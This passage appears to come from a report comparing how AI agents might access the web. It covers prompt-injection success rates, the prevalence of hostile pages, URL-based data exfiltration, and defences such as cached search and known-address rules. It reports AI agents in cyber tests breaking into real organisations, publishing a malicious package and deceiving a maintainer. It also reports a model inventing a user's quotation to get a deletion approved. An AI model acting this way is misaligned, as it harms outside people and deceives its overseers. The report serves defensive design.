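Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that compares models from several developers. It uses 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. The 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen. The benchmark estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. With 15 attempts, that chance was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Most of the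 others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without protections specific to injection, while the other models may have had some.

These scores can change quickly. In its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported a 2.0% chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts. By September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun including its fallback to older models, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

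Few figures are available for other companies' browsing agents. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found a browser attack rate only in Anthropic's. OpenAI had tested known attacks on its connectors, Google had published no injection results, and Meta offered a benchmark of 97 agent tasks. The Trajectory Labs test covered GPT-5.6 Sol only in Codex.

### How a small rate adds up

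Suppose a hostile page succeeds 0.1% of the time, about the rate for Fable 5 in auto mode. The chance that an agent resists one such page is 0.999. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success across 1,000 hostile pages is:

**1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63**

Real attack attempts aren't fully independent. In the July results, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 38% chance of at least one success in 15, but Anthropic reports 20.0%. We would expect this gap if some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, because repeated attempts at a very hard scenario add little to the chance of success.

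The same dependence can make a successful attack more damaging. A malicious page that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on many other copies that read it. An organisation with 500 identical agents might go a long time without an incident, then have dozens in one afternoon.

### How common hostile pages are

The 63% figure applies only when all 1,000 pages are hostile. To estimate how long an agent would take to encounter that many, an operator needs to know how common hostile pages are.

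Google searched for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and published its findings in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the archive collects 2–3 billion pages a month, and the search covered blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. SecurityWeek explains that Google looked for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms.

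Most of the prompt injections Google found on the web were fairly crude. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company's conclusion that most of the people who wrote them seemed to be running experiments or pranks. A number of sites contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, which Google thought were unlikely to work. Google also found attempts to steal data.

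In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported hidden instructions on live sites aimed at AI systems that summarise pages or review advertisements. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that the group documented 22 distinct techniques. Attackers have therefore moved beyond laboratory tests, but the count doesn't show how many pages use these techniques.

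*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how common injected instructions are and what the people who write them want. According to trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), the researchers also searched Common Crawl, for 3,963 known phrases and variants. They call their result a lower bound because the search may miss disguised instructions and those in other languages, and the archive may contain too few pages from behind logins.

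An agent may also meet fewer hostile instructions than a scan finds. According to the title of trackr.live's article, about half of the confirmed cases were in technical information that a server sends with a page. An agent that receives only the page's text might never see those instructions. Many pages in the archive also probably get few visitors of any kind.

The risk from open browsing depends heavily on how common hostile pages are, as a hypothetical example shows. If one page in 100,000 is hostile and an agent reads 50 pages per task, it meets a hostile page about once every 2,000 tasks. If 0.1% of attacks succeed, one succeeds about once every two million tasks. If one page in 1,000 is hostile instead, an attack succeeds about once every 20,000 tasks.

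These averages apply only to pages the agent comes across by chance. A narrow allow-list protects less well against a targeted attack, such as instructions in the parser agent's bug report, than against hostile pages found by chance.

### Harm to people outside the sandbox

An agent can also cause harm without reading anything hostile. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

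AISI had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The agents misused that internet access without escaping from their sandbox.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

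In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that this had sometimes depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The table doesn't support ranking the models, because most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, and some later agents reused what an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the right instructions. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

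Anthropic had disclosed similar failures a few days earlier. It searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found that models had broken into the systems of three organisations during six of those runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

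The three models behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued even after recognising that the company was real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It considered whether the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
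- An internal research model compromised a third organisation's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic sees the last result as a hopeful sign but warns that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told to attack something and misinformed about where they were. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing firm disclosed more cases on the same day as AISI.

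These incidents aren't enough to estimate how often ordinary agents take unsanctioned actions. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs and Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, but they used very different tests and counting rules. Both also asked models to break into something, which few users ask agents to do.

The incidents in Anthropic's report help show what an allow-list would have prevented. Two of the organisations were ordinary companies with systems on the public internet, so an allow-list limited to package sites would have blocked the attacks on them. It might not have blocked the upload of the malicious package, because the registry itself might have been on the list. But the model first had to open an email account with an outside provider, which a tight list would have prevented.

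AISI's most serious case took place on GitHub, which many ready-made allow-lists include. An allow-list of domains could therefore still have let the agent approach the maintainer. To prevent this, the operator would also have needed to block the agent from posting on GitHub while still allowing downloads. AISI's other evaluations already had finer network controls. It is now adding them to its cyber tests and will require a reason for each decision to allow internet access.

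### False content planted for AI systems

Google's scan also found website owners trying to influence how AI systems interpret their pages. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* lists manipulating search results as one of the categories. Google scanned pages, not the answers AI search tools give, so its findings show that people are trying this but not how often it works.

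In the July incidents, planted material reached automated systems through channels other than search answers. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and followed them. In Anthropic's tests, the malicious package was online for about an hour before the registry removed it, and 15 systems installed it in that time. One belonged to a security company, and Anthropic believes its scanner treated packages from that registry as safe.

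GitHub and the registry, PyPI, are both in Codex's ready-made preset, so that list would have done little to keep this material out.

The Icelandic referendum study is closer to ordinary search. The pages its reviewers flagged may not have been planted, but such pages appeared in about a third of the open-web answers, which suggests that a determined publisher wouldn't find it very hard to get a page into those answers.

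Defences against prompt injection do little to stop an agent from repeating false information it finds online. A probe looks for instructions, and a false unemployment rate contains none. An automatic reviewer checks the agent's actions, and reporting a figure to the user is what the agent is supposed to do. The agent could check the figure against a second source, but this fails if the second site copied the first. For official statistics, querying the statistics office directly would be better.

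### The case for open access

People who favour open access can point to rapid progress against hostile instructions. In the July browser test, which used 129 environments and 10 attempts in each, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against its successor, Opus 5, without safeguards. In auto mode, none succeeded against Opus 5. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is similarly optimistic, but mentions that OpenAI had said the problem might never be fully solved.

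This progress is real but uneven. Mythos 5, a more capable class of model than Opus 4.8, did hardly better in the same test, at 29.7%, so an operator can't assume a more capable model is harder to attack. The results for auto mode also come from fixed attacks, and Rehberger's tailored attacks got past auto mode.

The second argument, which follows from Willison's three ingredients, is that an attacker can steal only what the agent has. An agent that searches the literature from an empty sandbox without credentials has nothing worth stealing. A hostile page could still make its summary wrong, but if someone checked the result, the user would lose little more than time.

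This is a strong argument about theft of data the agent holds, and it justifies much wider web access for agents that hold nothing private. But it doesn't cover harm the agent does to others. Anthropic's test machines had no access to its customer data or sensitive internal systems, yet the models took credentials and data from outside organisations. Anthropic concludes that advanced agents can pose a substantial threat even in environments without sensitive information.

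Defenders of open access could fairly reply that these were cyber tests run without the usual safeguards. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. An ordinary research agent has no reason to break into anything, so the risk per task is probably far lower.

Open browsing may carry some risk even when the task is harmless, because agents sometimes work around restrictions to finish it. In internal traffic covering everyday work and test runs, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 doing this in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, the model invented a quotation from the user to get approval for a deletion. On the open web, an agent that does this can affect people who never agreed to use it. Protecting them requires limiting what the agent can send, because removing private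 data from the sandbox protects only the operator.

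## Ways of reading the web without open access

An operator can limit what an agent sends without confining it to a short list of sites. The agent might read stored copies of web pages, or open only addresses that existed before it began work. The operator can also copy whole databases into the sandbox in advance, or split the task so that the agent reading the web has no private data.

Limits on a search or browsing tool don't cover the commands an agent runs in its sandbox. If those commands can reach the network, an agent under an attacker's control can use them to bypass the tool's limits. Codex's default tier avoids this by keeping commands offline while still letting the agent search.

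### Cached pages

In a cached system, the agent requests pages from a store of copies that the provider has already collected. If the store doesn't have a page, the request fails. The website never receives the request, so an attacker who gets the agent to put private data in a web address can't collect it.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached content, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is meant for people at high risk of attack, such as executives, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

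The protection costs users a lot of features. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists these restrictions:

- Deep research, which runs long searches across many sources, is off.
- Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, is off.
- ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web and may not display images in its answers.
- Users can't give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editor.
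- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.
- On personal and self-serve business accounts, the setting blocks apps from contacting outside services or making changes when this conflicts with its protections.

Images are on the list because loading one sends a request to the server that holds it.

OpenAI acknowledges that a prompt injection can still reach ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode through a cached page or an uploaded file, and may change how ChatGPT behaves or make its answer wrong. Data can also still leave through apps. In larger organisations, administrators choose which apps stay available, and OpenAI advises them not to let apps make changes that an attacker might see. By that test, adding a note to a private document is much safer than posting a comment on a public website.

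Users with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. They are most likely to do so when a page is missing. This is the move to a looser tier that *q* represented in the exposure formula.

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex, which has its own search setting. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* gives three values: `disabled`, `cached` and `live`. Cached search is the default, but it changes to live search if the user chooses full access. A developer who chooses full access just to edit files elsewhere on the computer therefore gets live search unless they change the setting. According to OpenAI, cached search exposes the agent to less injected text than live pages do, but users should still treat the results as untrusted.

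Developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's models can also choose cached search. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, live access is the default, and an older preview version of the tool ignores the setting and always uses live access. A developer could test for live access by asking the agent to open a page on a server they control, then checking whether the server received a request.

Not every cache provides this protection. Claude's web fetch tool also stores pages, but it does so to improve performance and reduce repeated requests, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. A cache of that kind still contacts the website when it has no copy of a page, and that request can carry data out.

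Cached search works best for stable, popular pages. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that new or rarely visited pages may be missing, along with pages that require a login, depend on scripts or block crawlers (programs that collect web pages). OpenAI doesn't guarantee how soon it will refresh a given page. The parser agent could probably find the documentation for a popular package, but not a bug report filed this morning.

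A cached result may not include the date when OpenAI saved the page, so it can't prove what the page said at a given time. The search provider still receives the agent's queries, so caching hides a patient's name in a query from the websites in the results but not from the provider.

### Known addresses only

A system can also let the agent open live pages but restrict which addresses it may use. Vaughan (2026), in *Indexed Web Search*, reports that Codex added a mode in June 2026 that sends live search queries but opens only pages that OpenAI's server has approved. This should give fresher search results than the cache, but unlike the cache, it sends queries out live.

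Restricting which addresses an agent can open helps because an agent can write private data into an address, and websites commonly record the full address of each request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that this can happen in the background without the user noticing, for example when the agent loads an image.

OpenAI considered allowing links only to well-known sites, but found two problems. Many trusted sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first site can miss the real destination. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, because people visit far more than a few popular sites. If warnings were frequent, people might learn to click through them without thinking.

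OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation:

1. A crawler builds an index of public web addresses, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent wants to open an address, the system looks for an exact match in the index.
3. If there is a match, the agent can open the page automatically.
4. If there isn't, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

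A public web address that a crawler found independently of any conversation is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that an address the user types also counts as safe for that chat. OpenAI uses a related check in its browser, Atlas, and in deep research. OpenAI says that if the check detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, the system either blocks the request or shows the user what it would send. Showing the user only helps if they read the warning carefully, which Anthropic's testers rarely did with approval prompts.

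Anthropic's web fetch tool for Claude checks addresses against the conversation instead of a public index. Claude can open an address only if it has already appeared in the user's messages or in the results of certain tools, including web search, so it can't open one it has composed itself. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which limits how much data one request can carry, but by default it doesn't limit the number of requests.

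Anthropic's rule can allow an address that an attacker wrote, such as a link in the parser agent's bug report. The link can still lead the agent to a hostile page, but it can't contain the private code, because the attacker wrote it before the agent saw that code.

The rule failed when an attacker's page could supply further links. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, had used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links inside fetched pages. The fix makes some ordinary reading harder. For example, Claude may be able to open an online manual's contents page but then has to find each chapter's page through search or ask the user for its address.

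Information can also leak under OpenAI's rule, because the agent's choice of which public page to open can reveal a little about what it knows. Embrace the Red reports that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this. Under either rule, the pages the agent opens can still contain false content or hostile instructions.

How much an agent can affect other people depends on the tool it uses. A tool that only fetches text gives the agent little chance to harm an outside system, but an agent with a full browser could open a known page and submit a form there. To prevent this, an operator has to limit what the agent can do on a page as well as which pages it can open.

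Known-address rules work poorly for many reference data services, because a query often requires a new address. GeneGPT's requests to NCBI, for example, included the search term or record identifier in the address, and few of those addresses would already be in a public index or the conversation. An agent that needs such a database would have to query it through a separate tool with its own allow-list.

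### Separated browsing

The operator can instead let one agent read any page but give it no private data to leak. For the literature search, the researcher types a topic, and a browsing agent in an empty sandbox looks for papers and returns each one's title, year and identifier. A program checks the format and passes the list to a second agent, which has the researcher's notes but no network access.

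Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe a design in which a "privileged" model plans the work and a "quarantined" model reads the pages. The privileged model never sees the pages' text, only data the quarantined model has extracted in a strict format. If the privileged model also fixes its plan before the quarantined model reads anything, a hostile page can't add a step to it.

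The page can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. In one of their examples, an agent finds a company report online, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't make the agent take an unplanned action, but may be able to get harmful text into the email.

How much hostile text gets through depends on the format. A year has no room for an instruction, a title has some, and a free-form summary has plenty. A strict format doesn't protect against planted false information, because a false year has the same format as a true one.

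Private data can also leak through search queries. If the agent with the notes writes the queries, it may include something confidential, which the browsing agent will then send to the web. OpenAI recommends running public searches and lookups in private records as separate requests. Finishing all the public searches first is safer, but then the agent can't use the notes to decide what to search for.

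This makes separation awkward when researching an unfamiliar software error. The parser agent has to base its search on private code, and a useful answer may be several paragraphs of explanation with code to copy. A format loose enough to carry that answer could also carry an attacker's instructions.

When Ji, Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, which isolates every tool from the others, task success fell by up to 34%. A system that separates only web reading might lose fewer tasks. But if users moved all the failed tasks to open access, a 34% loss would put about a third of the work back in the loosest tier.

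Separation doesn't protect people outside the sandbox, but the operator can reduce the risk to them by giving the browsing agent cached pages instead of the live web.

### Local snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of a database that the operator makes before the agent starts. Like the read-only mirror in the earlier comparison of allow-list entries, it keeps the agent's queries on the operator's machines and gives the agent no outside connection.

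The agent must not have access to the process that makes the snapshots, or it could use that process to get out of the sandbox, as happened with OpenAI's package service. Snapshots can also remove a reason for agents to look for a way out. If OpenAI had copied the missing protein database file in advance, the agent that needed it could have continued without the network.

Anthropic puts an average web page at about 10 kB. At that size, a copy of the 6.1 million Wikipedia documents in the earlier search tests would take about 61 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. ClimbMix's 553 million documents would need about 5.5 TB, not counting a search index. Some services are harder to copy because they also do calculations. To replace BLAST, for example, the operator would have to run its matching program as well as store the sequences.

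Records become outdated between copies. Suppose that 1% of a database's records change each month, spread evenly, and the operator makes a new copy once a month. About 0.5% of the records will be out of date on average. If a task uses five records chosen at random, the chance that at least one is outdated is:

**1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 2.5%**

The real figure may be higher, because people often ask about whatever has just changed. When an operator copies the data can matter more than how often. A statistics office usually publishes its unemployment rate on a known day each month, so an operator who copies the tables that evening will have the current rate for weeks, while one who copies them the day before will have the old rate for nearly as long.

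A snapshot can have a definite date, unlike a cached web page. The operator can record when it made each copy, keep old versions and rerun a task on exactly the same data. This helps when someone later needs to check how the agent reached an answer.

The copy can still contain hostile or false records, and may keep them after the original database has removed them. The malicious package in Anthropic's tests was online for about an hour. A month has about 720 hours, so an operator who copied the registry at a random time each month would have about a 1 in 720 chance of including that package. But a copy that included it would keep it for the whole month.

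On average, then, the package would be available to the agent for as long as it was on the live registry. The operator could shorten that time by holding each copy for a few days before release and deleting anything the source withdraws in the meantime, but the data would be a few days older.

### Comparing the options

The ratings in the table are judgements based on how each design works, for an agent that has private data and whose commands have no other network access. Separated browsing has no row because an operator can combine it with any kind of web access. It protects the private data, but the browsing agent's coverage of the web and its risks to others still depend on which kind of access it uses.

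| Access | Hostile input | Data leaving | Harm to others | Coverage | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Only from files already in the sandbox | None | None while the agent works | Files in the sandbox | As old as the files |
| Local snapshot | Also from records that outsiders submitted | None | None while the agent works | The copied databases | Date of the last copy |
| Allow-list | From anyone who can publish on a listed site | Through queries and uploads to listed sites | Possible on listed sites, or through them | Listed sites | Live |
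| Cached web | From any page in the provider's store | Queries reach the provider, but not the websites | None through browsing | Broad, but misses many new, niche and login-only pages | Varies by page |
| Known addresses | From any page the agent may open | Small leaks through the choice of page, plus search queries | Low if the tool only reads pages | Broad, but excludes most database queries | Mostly live |
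| Open web | From any public page | To any public address | Possible on any public system | The whole public web | Live |
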